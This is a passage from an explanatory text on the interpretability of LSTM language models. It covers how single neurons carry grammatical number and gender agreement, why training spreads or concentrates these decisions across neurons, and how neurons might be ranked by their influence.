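| the boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy | 100 | – | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
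| the boy near Pat | 99.3 | – | – |
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Removing neuron 776 seriously harms number agreement only when the subject is plural, and removing 988 does so only when it is singular. In those cases, if a second noun of the opposite number comes just before the verb, accuracy falls close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. No other neuron consistently had this effect. Some of the 1,300 tests would show large effects by chance, but De Cao and colleagues found the same two neurons with a different search method, and Lakretz and colleagues report that their key findings held in networks trained from other random starting points.

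Removing neuron 776 lowers accuracy by 20 points even when there is no competing noun, as in "The boys openly and deliberately". When there is one, as in "the boys near the car", accuracy falls by 44 points.

The results also depend on the mix of test sentences. On sentences from a real corpus, removing neuron 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9 to 75.3 percent, but removing 988, the singular neuron, had no effect large enough to report, so tests on that corpus alone would have missed it.

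### From the subject to the verb

The gates let one neuron keep grammatical number across several words. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", neuron 988 has to write the number of "boy", hold it without letting "cars" overwrite it, and output it in time for the verb.

At "boy", the forget gate of neuron 988 drops and its input gate opens. The candidate value is negative, so the cell state becomes strongly negative. If the subject is "boys", the input gate stays nearly shut and the cell stores little. The input gate of neuron 776 instead opens for plural subjects and stays nearly shut for singular ones. Setting a nearly empty neuron to zero changes little, which probably explains why removing either neuron hurts only one kind of sentence.

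The input gate starts to close at the word right after the subject, but it does not reach zero there. It then closes fully and stays closed through "cars", so the plural noun never enters the cell. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number. In "the school teachers", for instance, the network must still be able to replace the number of "school" with that of "teachers".

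To hold the number, the forget gate stays close to 1 between subject and verb.

The network predicts the verb after reading "cars", so at that step the neuron must output what it stored three words earlier without taking in "cars" itself. It can do this because its input gate is shut while its output gate is open.

The released value and the neuron's output weights to singular verbs are both negative, so their product is positive and raises the score of "greets". Lakretz and colleagues plotted both neurons' output weights to all the verbs in their sentences and found that the weights to singular and plural forms formed two separate groups. Two neurons they chose arbitrarily for comparison, 651 and 1300, showed no such separation. Both number neurons are in the second layer, which they must be to contribute directly to the choice of verb.

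The two neurons also suppress each other. Each connects to the other's input and forget gates with positive weights, and its hidden value is negative when it is active. An active singular neuron therefore pushes the plural neuron's gates towards zero, and vice versa, which makes it less likely that both are active at once.

### When to open and when to close

This account doesn't explain how the gates of neuron 988 open for the right word. They have to open for "boy" and close for "car" in "the boy near the car", but they would have to open for "car" if the sentence began with "the car". The word alone therefore isn't enough, and the gates also need information about the sentence's structure, which has to come from other neurons.

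Lakretz and colleagues tested whether the neurons encode how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence, measured by the number of phrases still open at that word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth normally grows with a word's position in the sentence, so they chose 4,033 words from 1,303 sentences such that the two were unrelated. A linear model using the hidden values of all the neurons explained 85 percent of the variation in depth.

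A small group of neurons in this model had unusually large weights. For most sentences with a noun between subject and verb, removing this group lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size, although the result was borderline for "the boys near the car" (p = 0.052). One neuron in the group, 1150, was easy to interpret. Its cell state rises from the subject to its verb and drops right after that verb, even when another verb comes in between, as in a relative clause.

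Neuron 1150 also has strong connections to the gates of both number neurons. Its weights to the forget gates of 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average weight into those gates, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. While 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1, which preserves the stored number, and the input gates towards 0, which keeps other words from overwriting it. When 1150 turns negative after the verb, the number neurons can store the number of a new subject.

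The weights show that neuron 1150 could control the number neurons, 776 and 988, but they are weaker evidence that it does so alone. If it were the only controller, removing it should lower accuracy about as much as removing 776 or 988. Removing it didn't consistently bring accuracy down to chance, as removing those neurons did, so other neurons may also help control them.

In all seven sentence types the subject is also the first noun, so a network could do well by remembering only the first noun. A later study of an Italian-language network, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020), makes this an unlikely explanation. It tested sentences such as "the son says that the friend next to the boy knows", which have two subjects in succession. The main number neuron returned to baseline after "says", then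 stored the number of "friend" and kept it past "boy".

### The rest of the network follows the last noun

Removing either number neuron does not seriously harm agreement in "the boys greet", so the subject's number must also be available elsewhere. To find it, Lakretz and colleagues left out neurons 776 and 988 and trained a linear classifier to read the number from the remaining cell states when the subject appeared. They then applied the same classifier at each of the other words in sentences like "the boys near the car".

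The classifier's score was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random plural-subject sentence as more plural than a random singular-subject one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 is consistently wrong. The AUC stayed fairly high up to the second "the", then fell to about 0 at the second noun, because the remaining neurons now carried the number of "car" instead of the subject's. Classifiers that read only neuron 776 or only neuron 988 stayed accurate throughout.

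Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range neurons in the second layer by their output weights. These weights separate singular from plural verbs, much as those of 776 and 988 do. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of ten, based on 1,000 such sets. So "many" here means at least ten, not hundreds, although the search would have missed any neurons that affect the verb only through other neurons.

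This example uses invented values to illustrate how the two codes could produce the pattern in the table. Suppose a number neuron adds 2.0 to the margin in favour of the subject's number, and each of ten short-range neurons adds 0.15 in favour of the last noun's number.

| Sentence up to the verb | Margin | Without the number neuron | Without one short-range neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.35 |
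| the boys near the car | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.65 |

In the short sentence, the two codes agree, and removing any one neuron can't flip the decision. When "car" comes between subject and verb, the short-range neurons favor the wrong verb form and the number neuron has to outweigh them, so removing it flips the decision. Someone who tested only easy sentences would therefore conclude that number agreement is distributed, while someone who tested only hard ones would conclude that it depends on one neuron. The network has both a local and a distributed code for the same information, and the difficulty of the sentence determines which one a removal exposes.

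The example also suggests why the intact network makes mistakes. Lakretz and colleagues found that the number neurons are almost always right even when the network picks the wrong verb, and suspect that the short-range neurons overrule them. If so, mistakes should become rarer as the competing noun gets further from the verb and its effect fades. The table fits this prediction. Adding "kindly" raises accuracy from 87.2 to 91.2 percent after "the boy near the cars", and from 92.0 to 99.2 percent after "the boys near the car". *Do LSTMs See Gender?* (2022) likewise found that a French LSTM had more trouble with competing nouns in short phrases than in long ones, the opposite of what studies find in people.

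The invented numbers don't fit every result. In "the boys near the cars", both nouns are plural, so the short-range neurons should be enough, yet removing neuron 776 lowers accuracy from 99.0 to 78.3 percent. Removing neuron 988 does not lower accuracy nearly as much on "the boy near the car", so something else must be helping the network with singular agreement.

### Singular as the default

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, traced this help to the constants in the gates and candidate values, which don't change from sentence to sentence. Even with no other input, a neuron adds σ(b_i) × tanh(b_g) to its cell at every step. Each addition may be small, but if the resulting hidden values across many neurons favour singular verbs on balance, the network will predict a singular verb unless something in the sentence outweighs them.

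To measure this, they split each neuron's value into a part from a chosen source and a part from everything else, and follow both parts through the gates to the output. They can then check which verb would score higher based on one part alone. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs for three such sources in the Gulordava network. The "constants" column also includes the network's starting state.

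| Sentence up to the verb | Full network | Subject only | Constants only | Subject, without the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boys | 100 | 100 | 32.7 | 100 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| the boy | 100 | 73.3 | 97.3 | 69.7 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |

The constants almost always favour a singular verb. To predict a plural verb, the network needs evidence from a plural subject, and that evidence is enough on its own. A singular subject provides weaker evidence, and part of the network's success on singular sentences comes from the constants' bias. Jumelet and colleagues call this default reasoning.

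The default to the singular comes from the LSTM layers and outweighs the output layer's constants, which favour the plural. Word counts don't explain this default in any simple way, since the plural verbs in these tests were more than five times as frequent in the training text as the singular ones, partly because "greet" is also the form for "I", "you" and the infinitive. Lakretz and colleagues had proposed that a network in difficulty would fall back on the more frequent plural, which would explain why singular subjects are harder to keep across a plural noun. The decomposition suggests that the network as a whole defaults to the singular, so the greater difficulty with singular subjects needs another explanation.

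The size of the effect depends on how the method divides credit among inputs to the same nonlinear function. For "the boy", accuracy without the constants is 69.7 percent with one way of dividing credit and 7.7 percent with another, though the singular preference appears with both.

A singular default would explain why removing the two number neurons does not have symmetrical effects. Without 776, the network loses its strongest evidence for the plural, so it may choose a singular verb even when both nouns are plural. Without 988, the default still favors a singular verb, as does the last noun if it is singular. The default can be overcome only when the last noun before the verb is plural, and accuracy in those sentences falls to 54.2 percent.

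The same asymmetry appeared in many networks trained on Italian. Lakretz and colleagues took the Italian network that Gulordava and colleagues had released and trained 19 more like it from different random starting points. They ranked the neurons in each network by how much removing each one hurt performance, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy reached chance after two removals and eventually fell to about 10 percent, which means the networks chose the singular verb nearly every time.

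Lakretz and colleagues interpret the below-chance accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun as a default towards the singular. This accuracy alone is not enough to prove a default, because the singular noun before the verb would also bias the network towards a singular verb. Better evidence is that all 20 networks performed better on singular subjects followed by a plural noun.

### One to five neurons for gender in French

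If the pattern is general, it should appear with other grammatical features too. French adjectives and many participles take a masculine or feminine form to match a noun, and a noun's gender usually can't be guessed from its meaning. In "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), the adjective has to match the feminine "robe", even though the masculine "sac" comes between them.

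In *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025) trained eight LSTMs on French Wikipedia, each with two layers of 650 neurons. Five had separate weights for reading input words and scoring output words, and three used the same weights for both. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and tested agreement with up to 11 words between the noun and the word that agrees with it, with and without a competing noun. Each network had between one and five neurons whose removal significantly reduced accuracy, by more than 40 percent in some constructions with a noun of the other gender. The same neurons mattered for both adjectives and participles.

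In the network they describe most fully, neuron 1098 mattered for gender in general, 870 for gender when the noun was plural, and 958 for sentences with longer distances or a competing noun. The gender neurons became active at the noun and often kept a steady cell state up to the adjective, as 776 and 988 do for number. Neuron 958 kept information about clause structure, roughly as 1150 does in English. *Do LSTMs See Gender?* had found that accuracy on gender differed between singular and plural nouns and proposed looking for gender neurons by removing neurons. A neuron like 870 could well explain some of that difference.

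Feminine agreement became much less accurate, while masculine agreement remained largely intact. Sukumaran and colleagues connect this to default reasoning, in which the network would choose the masculine without evidence and the gender neurons would mainly supply evidence for the feminine. Jumelet and colleagues had found a masculine default for English pronouns. Part of it was in the output layer, where the constant was 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". That difference alone would make "he" about five times as probable as "she". Here the default was also the more common form, since "he" appeared nearly four times as often in the training text.

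Removing one neuron at a time can't settle whether masculine is a default, because masculine agreement would also survive each removal if it were encoded redundantly. Sukumaran and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that masculine may be "redundantly or diffusely encoded". Decomposing the French networks, as Jumelet and colleagues did with the English one, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

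When Lakretz and colleagues tested gender agreement in their 20 Italian networks, removing a single neuron sharply lowered average performance for both masculine and feminine subjects followed by a noun of the other gender. After three neurons were removed, performance was 56 percent for masculine subjects and 52 percent for feminine ones. Neither fell below chance, and the researchers found no default gender. Across languages and features, reliance on a few neurons is therefore more consistent than the presence of a default.

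The number of neurons also varies, and the English division into a singular neuron and a plural neuron is only one of the solutions that training produces. Of the 20 Italian networks, 19 developed number neurons with the same gate behaviour as in English, but in seven of them the top neuron stored both numbers, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. Neuron 815 does this in the released Italian network.

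### One store for one number

Two neurons should not be enough to carry the numbers of two subjects over long distances at once. In "the son that the girls near the father love avoids the dog", the network has to keep the number of "son" for "avoids" while also keeping the number of "girls" for "love". The long-range neurons already hold the number of "son", and the short-range neurons will have switched to the number of "father". Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that an Italian network would fail on the inner verb and succeed on the outer one, even though the outer verb is further from its subject.

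As predicted, when the two subjects differed in number, the network got the inner verb wrong more than half the time, usually giving it the number of the outer subject. It did better than chance on the outer verb, and also on the inner verb when nothing separated it from its subject ("the son that the girls love avoids"), because there the short-range neurons could help. This supports the two-code account more strongly than another removal experiment would have, because the account predicts a specific failure in an undamaged network. When 61 Italian speakers read the same kinds of sentence, they also made more mistakes on the inner verb, but stayed slightly above chance on the hardest type.

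Rare training examples may not be the whole explanation. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on artificial sentences with several levels of nesting in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* All the networks could handle longer distances than they had seen in training, but none could systematically handle deeper nesting.

The reason the long-range code is so concentrated is less certain. In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the gates are responsible. A gate acts directly on the memory of one neuron and only indirectly on others. To protect a number spread over a hundred neurons, the network would have to close a hundred input gates at "near" and keep a hundred forget gates open until the verb. If one neuron stores the number, the network needs to control only one of each. Over a short distance the number doesn't need protection,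 so there is no such pressure. The idea fits the results, but testing it would require comparing networks trained with and without gates, which Lakretz and colleagues left for later work.

Transformers have no such memory cells, and removing neurons from them has given weaker results. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven transformer language models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they removed the 1 percent of units (roughly 700 to 1,300, depending on the model) that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy fell by 7.61 percent on average, compared with 1.68 percent for random units, and the average for individual models ranged from 0.76 to 20.91 percent. These figures don't show that transformers lack an equivalent of neuron 776, because Kryvosheieva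 and colleagues chose units by their response, not by how much removing them reduced accuracy, and averaged over many phenomena that don't involve long-distance agreement.

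## Why does training spread a decision over many neurons?

Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next word, regardless of how many neurons it uses. One neuron could in principle carry the choice between "greets" and "greet" as well as a hundred, and the Gulordava network comes close to this when the subject and verb are far apart. When they are closer together, and in several of the other LSTMs described above, more neurons carry it. There are at least six reasons for this spread. Some follow from the arithmetic of any output layer, others from recurrence or a shortage of neurons, and researchers have tested few of them directly in an LSTM.

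### Every active neuron gets a share

After each prediction, training computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. Take a choice between two verb forms, and let m be the score of the correct form minus the score of the wrong one. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). If w_j is neuron j's output weight to the correct form minus its weight to the wrong one, one step changes it by

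```
Δw_j = η × p × h_j
```

where h_j is the neuron's hidden value, p is the probability the network gave to the wrong form, and η is a constant that sets the step size. The neuron's direct contribution is h_j × w_j, so the step raises it by η × p × h_j², which is never negative. Every neuron with a non-zero value gets a share, whether or not the decision needs it.

Suppose the ten neurons in the earlier example start with output weights of zero. One training step gives B the largest share of the new margin, 24 percent, and gives nine of the ten neurons at least 1 percent each. The remaining neuron, H, has a hidden value of 0.04 and gets almost nothing.

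Over many sentences, these steps cancel if a neuron has the same value for singular and plural subjects, because the two kinds of sentence push its weight in opposite directions. The net change in a neuron's weight is roughly proportional to the difference between its average values for singular and plural subjects. Few neurons in an LSTM will have a difference of exactly zero, because each one reads the whole previous hidden state. Once the network predicts well, p is close to zero and all the updates shrink together, so training doesn't remove the neurons that contribute little.

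But training also changes the hidden values, and these changes favour concentrating the decision in a few neurons. The correction to a neuron's hidden value is proportional to its output weight, so a neuron that already contributes a lot also improves fastest. No published experiment seems to have separated the two effects in a recurrent network.

### Many small weights or one large one

Suppose k neurons carry the same signal, each with a hidden value of 1, and the decision needs a total contribution of 1. Any weights that add up to 1 will do. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, penalises the sum of the squared weights. The average of the squares can't be less than the square of the average, so

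```
Σ w_j² / k  ≥  (Σ w_j / k)²  =  1/k²      and therefore      Σ w_j²  ≥  1/k
```

The smallest possible squared norm is 1/k, and the network reaches it only when every weight is 1/k. With k = 100, the squared norm is 0.01, compared with 1 when a single neuron carries all the weight, and losing one neuron changes the output by 1 percent. Plain gradient descent from zero reaches the same equal weights without a penalty, because identical neurons receive identical updates.

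This calculation leaves out the input weights that each neuron needs to produce its signal. In the simplest case, each neuron is linear, with one input weight u and one output weight w, and has to contribute u × w = 1/k. The sum of squares u² + w² is smallest when u = w, where it equals 2/k. Across k neurons, the total is 2, regardless of k.

| Number of copies | Squared output weights, signal given | Squared input and output weights | Output lost with one neuron |
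|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2 | 1% |

So weight decay favours spreading when the copies already exist, but it doesn't encourage the network to create them. Unlike in this linear case, an LSTM neuron's hidden value can't exceed 1, so a lone neuron needs a large output weight to make a large contribution, which favours spreading. But every additional copy needs weights for three gates as well as for its candidate value, which favours using fewer neurons. Here too, nobody seems to have tested the effect directly by varying weight decay in an LSTM and counting the neurons that contribute.

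### Averaging out noise

In practice, neurons that carry copies of the same signal are never identical. Suppose each of k neurons carries the signal plus its own independent error with variance s². If each neuron has weight 1/k, the error in the total has variance k × s²/k² = s²/k, so a hundred copies reduce the typical error by a factor of ten. A network that spreads a decision this way will make fewer mistakes, which is one reason training would favor it.

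The benefit depends on the errors being independent. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance is s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k), which never falls below ρ × s². With ρ = 0.2, the variance is 0.28 s² for ten copies and still about 0.21 s² for a hundred. Errors in a recurrent layer are likely to be correlated, since all the neurons receive the same words and previous hidden state. That is probably why adding "Wonderful" to a review could distort thousands of sentiment inputs at once.

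Noisy copies do appear in image classifiers. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) found that when the last hidden layer of a convolutional network is wide enough, its neurons split into groups that carry identical information and differ only by independent noise. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a related test, which used random subsets of the last layer's neurons to classify images. The error fell with the inverse square root of the subset's size, as it does when averaging independent estimates.

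Doimo and colleagues found these copies in wide networks only when training included regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay) and the network made no errors on its training data. This suggests that a network first uses its neurons to fit the data, then makes copies with its remaining capacity. *Shannon observables* (2025) measures how information about handwritten digits is distributed across neurons. Its results also fit the idea that more capacity leaves more room for redundancy, while tighter capacity may make single neurons more critical.

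These networks are not recurrent. The closest LSTM result comes from Donnelly and Roegiest, who found that most random sets of 100 neurons predicted sentiment better than the sentiment neuron did. This result fits the averaging account, but they did not measure whether the neurons' errors were independent.

### What dropout adds

Dropout silences a random fraction q of the neurons at each training step and multiplies the remaining values by 1/(1 − q) to compensate. A neuron with direct contribution d_j then contributes d_j/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q, and otherwise nothing. Its average contribution is still d_j, but it now has a variance of d_j² × q/(1 − q). The neurons drop out independently, so the variances add up:

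```
variance of the margin = q/(1 − q) × Σ_j d_j²
```

With a squared-error loss, dropout adds exactly this variance to the average loss. With the two-option loss above, it adds approximately the variance times p(1 − p)/2, where p is again the probability of the wrong form. In both cases, a larger sum of squared contributions increases the average loss that training minimizes.

This sum depends on the effective number of contributors, N_eff, because Σ d_j² = (Σ |d_j|)²/N_eff. If all contributions have the same sign, reducing the penalty at a given margin means raising N_eff. In the ten-neuron example, the squares add up to 3.42. Ten equal contributions of 0.2 would give the same margin of 2.0 with a sum of squares of only 0.40. Part of the difference comes from the two opposing neurons, I and J, since dropout also penalises large contributions that cancel.

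Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, proved a strong version of this for linear networks with one hidden layer. They write that dropout favours hidden nodes with "limited overall influence rather than a few important ones". In these networks, dropout's penalty is a sum over neurons of the squared size of the input weights times the squared size of the output weights. The penalty is smallest when the product of the two sizes is the same for every neuron. Any network of this kind can be converted into one with equal products that computes the same function, so a network with unequal products can't be optimal.

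Mianjy and colleagues' proof requires that the hidden neurons can be mixed freely, by rotating the space they span, without changing what the network computes. An LSTM doesn't allow this, because its gates act on each neuron separately. Their conclusion may still hold approximately for the last step to the output, but not for the stored memory.

Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) provide better evidence that the penalty itself operates in LSTMs. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, they derived a similar penalty for deep networks, which weights each squared hidden value by how strongly uncertain predictions depend on it, and trained LSTM language models with this penalty instead of dropout. The table gives the best perplexity on held-out text from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the network is choosing among,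 so lower is better.

| Training method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, tuned | 112.04 |
| Derived penalty | 84.52 |
| Dropout | 73.76 |
| Derived penalty and added noise | 72.99 |

Without any of these measures, the best perplexity was around 120. The penalty alone achieves most of dropout's improvement, and adding suitable noise to the weight updates achieves the rest. The weighting by uncertainty was essential, since a version that treated all words equally lowered perplexity only to 108.76. This weighting also makes the pressure to spread fade once a network is confident. At a margin of 2.0, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.105, and at 5.0 it is less than 0.007.

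Wei and colleagues measured perplexity, not how many neurons each prediction used. *Dropout improves Recurrent Neural Networks for Handwriting Recognition* (2013) provides slightly more relevant measurements. With dropout, the weights from the top LSTM layer to the output were smaller, the LSTM's own weights tended to be larger, and the neurons' values covered a wider range. The paper suggests that stronger activations make neurons "more independently helpful" when others may be missing. Smaller output weights are consistent with a decision spread over many neurons. But a smaller weight times a larger hidden value can give the same contribution as before, so the measurements don't show how evenly the neurons contributed.

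In other networks, dropout seems to encourage something like copying. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found that neurons' input weights tended to line up in a few distinct directions, so many neurons came to respond to nearly the same combination of inputs.

### Mixing at every step

A feedforward network passes a signal through each layer once, while a recurrent layer feeds every neuron's hidden value back to all its neurons at the next time step. In an LSTM layer of 650 neurons, each value has 2,600 outgoing recurrent weights, four for each receiving neuron. Even counting those four weights as one connection, there are 650 routes from one neuron to another over two steps and 422,500 over three.

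The number of routes between neurons is a poor measure of how much signal travels along them. A linear layer whose recurrent weights are drawn independently from a bell curve gives a rough guide. If a signal starts in one neuron of such a layer, then after one step the effective number of neurons, calculated from their values, is about 2/π times the layer's width, or 414 out of 650. An LSTM can contain this spread, because training makes its weights far from random and its gates can block what arrives. But a signal can spread without any particular weights, so the LSTM has to learn specific ones to contain it.

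A signal can reach every neuron and still be very simple. This is clearest in low-rank recurrent networks, which neuroscientists use as models. In the rank-one case, the weight from neuron i to neuron j is m_j × n_i, so neuron j receives m_j × Σ_i n_i h_i. The sum reduces the network's state to one number, and every neuron j receives that same number scaled by its own m_j.

*Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) measures something similar in small trained networks. The experimenters reduced a network's state to its leading principal components, the directions in which its states vary most, then let the network continue and found the smallest number of components that still reproduced every output. On a task that required remembering a cue over a delay, plain recurrent networks of four widths needed 4, 6, 14 and 17 components. This was more at each width than for copying a short sequence,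 so longer memory took up more of the state. But a component can involve one neuron or all of them, so these numbers don't show how many neurons the networks used.

Only argument therefore supports the idea that mixing causes LSTMs to spread decisions over many neurons. One could test this by comparing ordinary LSTMs with ones whose neurons each receive only their own previous values.

### More features than neurons

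A network may also need to track more properties of its input than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that, by the pigeonhole principle, some properties must then share a neuron. Researchers call this sharing "superposition".

Two neurons can store four features without spreading any of them. Each neuron uses positive values for one feature and negative values for another, much as neuron 815 in the Italian network stores singular and plural with opposite signs. Neither neuron has a sign left for a fifth feature. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, found that a network with five features and two neurons arranged the features as a pentagon, so at least four of them involve both neurons. Neighbouring features point 72 degrees apart, so when the network reads out one,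 it also picks up the other at cos 72°, or about 31 percent of its strength. This interference does little damage if the features rarely occur together.

Having to remember past inputs makes the shortage of neurons worse. A network that must reproduce each input after a fixed delay has to store every recent occurrence of each feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the requirement as d × (τ + 1) items for d features and a delay of τ steps. By that formula, 100 features remembered for nine steps make 1,000 items, more than the 650 neurons in a layer of the Gulordava network.

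Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on this task and varied the delay. With two neurons and a delay of one step, a network kept three of the five features. As the delay grew, it eventually kept only the most important one. A network kept a feature for the whole delay or not at all, since remembering it for part of the time would not help. An overloaded network therefore makes some features share neurons and forgets others, and only the sharing can spread a decision over many neurons.

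These networks had no gates, most had only two neurons, and their inputs at different times were independent, unlike words in a sentence. The experiments show that memory demands can force recurrent neurons to share, but not how much sharing happens in an LSTM language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a neuron responding to several unrelated things doesn't by itself imply superposition.

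Transformers seem to spread some features over many neurons and dedicate neurons to others. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for over 100 features in seven transformer language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features, such as the phrase "social security", by combinations of shared neurons. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether a text is Python code. In larger models, features depended on fewer neurons on average, though individual features varied. A shortage of neurons therefore seems to affect rare and specific features more than general ones. Number agreement is common and important enough for training to dedicate neurons to it.

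### What keeps a decision in few neurons

The equation for the cell state contains no sum over neurons, so one neuron can keep its value separate from the others' for many steps, as the number neurons do. In a plain recurrent network, the full weight matrix mixes the neurons' values at every step. Sharma and colleagues found that in their linear networks, the representation of an input rotated to a new direction at each step and shrank until it disappeared.

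Lakretz and colleagues suspected that a concentrated code is easier to protect because fewer gates need control. A simple calculation shows how this could produce both kinds of code. Let a be the cost of the output weight if one neuron does everything, so that k neurons cost a/k, and let c be the cost of controlling the gates of one neuron. Then

```
total cost = a/k + c × k      with its minimum at      k = √(a/c)
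```

If control carries the same penalty as the output weight, one neuron is best. If its penalty is a hundredth as large, ten are best. If the value needs no protection, as over short distances, the total penalty keeps falling as the number of neurons, k, grows. These penalties are invented and nobody has measured them in an LSTM, but the formula matches the pattern in number agreement.

Researchers also tend to apply dropout to LSTMs in ways that preserve stored memory. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014) recommends it only for connections between layers, not for those between time steps. The paper calculates that dropout then affects information L + 1 times in a network with L layers, no matter how long the network stores it. If dropout instead erased each stored value with a probability of 0.2 at every step, a value held in one neuron would survive ten steps only 11 percent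 of the time, so training would strongly favor keeping copies. *Recurrent Dropout without Memory Loss* (2016) applies dropout to recurrent connections, but in a form designed to avoid this loss. Dropout therefore encourages spreading mainly in how a stored value enters and leaves a layer.

Sparsity penalties favour solutions with few active neurons or few non-zero weights. The most common one penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Suppose two neurons carry a signal with strengths of 1.0 and 0.9, and together they must contribute 1. With weight decay, they contribute 55 and 45 percent of the total. With the absolute-value penalty, the stronger neuron contributes all of it, even though the other is nearly as strong. Radford and colleagues used this kind of penalty in the classifier that led them to the sentiment neuron, so the penalty partly explains why that classifier used few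 neurons. The penalty did not act on the LSTM itself, and no study seems to have added sparsity penalties to an LSTM's training and then tested how much the LSTM relied on single neurons.

### Experiments that change the spread

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran the best-known experiments on what makes networks depend on single neurons. They trained some non-recurrent image classifiers on correct labels and others on data with some labels shuffled, which a network can learn only by memorising. As they set neurons or whole feature maps to zero in random order, accuracy on the training data fell much faster in the networks trained with shuffled labels.

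The difference also appeared without shuffled labels. Among 200 networks with the same structure and the same correctly labelled data, the five that generalised best withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that generalised worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network needs. Using more neurons can therefore make a network more fragile if each one stores something different.

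They also varied dropout, silencing 10, 20 or 30 percent of neurons during training. All the networks tolerated removals up to about the fraction they had trained with. Past that point, the memorising networks lost accuracy quickly. The networks trained on correct labels were about equally robust whichever dropout fraction they had trained with.

The penalty derived above keeps falling as the number of copies grows, but most of the drop comes early. Going from one copy to four removes 75 percent of the penalty, and going from four to a hundred removes only another 24 percent. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network will develop just enough copies to keep working under the dropout used in training. At a dropout rate of 30 percent, all four copies would be dropped at once less than 1 percent of the time.

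Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard average and spread during training, had a clearer effect. Convolutional networks trained with it were consistently more robust to removals, and their feature maps were less selective for single classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that both batch normalisation and dropout reduced the class information in single units of a scene-recognition network. This result is more favourable to dropout, but it comes from a different measure and a higher dropout rate, 50 percent in one layer.

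Two studies of control networks, also without recurrence, show how much depends on the task. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) trained a robot controller with 20 percent dropout and removed the neurons of one layer in ten groups. Only a few of the removals changed the robot's movement greatly, and none completely destroyed its ability to make a movement. They didn't train a controller without dropout for comparison, so the result can't be credited to dropout.

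*How Do You Act?* (Meyes, Schneider and Meisen, 2020) used the same network design for three tasks. Removing 120 of the 400 neurons in the first layer made no difference to balancing a pole on a cart, but most such removals harmed performance when the network first had to swing the pole up. The paper notes that a removal may be harmless because other neurons carry the same information or because the network never used the missing ones. Training has spread the decision only in the first case.

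No one seems to have published an experiment that trains the same LSTM with different amounts of dropout or weight decay and then compares the effects of removing neurons. The nearest result on width comes from Hasani and colleagues, who found that single neurons respond more weakly in larger LSTMs, but did not test in that comparison whether the networks needed those neurons. Number agreement would be a good task for the dropout experiment. If dropout's penalty matters as much as the algebra implies, LSTMs trained with more dropout should tolerate the removal of more neurons before they fail on sentences like "the boys near the car".

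## How can neurons be ranked by influence?

Finding the neurons that matter most to a decision requires a score for each one. The most direct method is to remove each neuron in turn and record how far the margin falls. In the Gulordava network this takes 1,300 extra runs per sentence, or 780,000 for a set of 600 sentences, and it still misses neurons that can compensate for each other. Researchers have therefore proposed many other scores. Some need less computation and some handle redundancy better, but several measure something other than influence.

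### Scores that need one run or none

The simplest score is the size of a neuron's hidden value, |h_j|, which a single run gives for every neuron. It measures how active a neuron is, but not how the rest of the network uses its value. In the ten-neuron example, it ranks B first (0.90), then E and J (0.80 each), then A (0.60). But A contributes the most to the decision, E contributes only 0.2, and J counts against the decision.

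The direct contribution, h_j × (v_Aj − v_Bj), also takes a single run. It ranks A first and B second. J comes last when sorted by signed contribution and third by absolute size, so we have to decide whether we want the neurons that support the decision or those that matter in either direction. Because the score covers only the last step, all 650 neurons in the first layer tie at zero.

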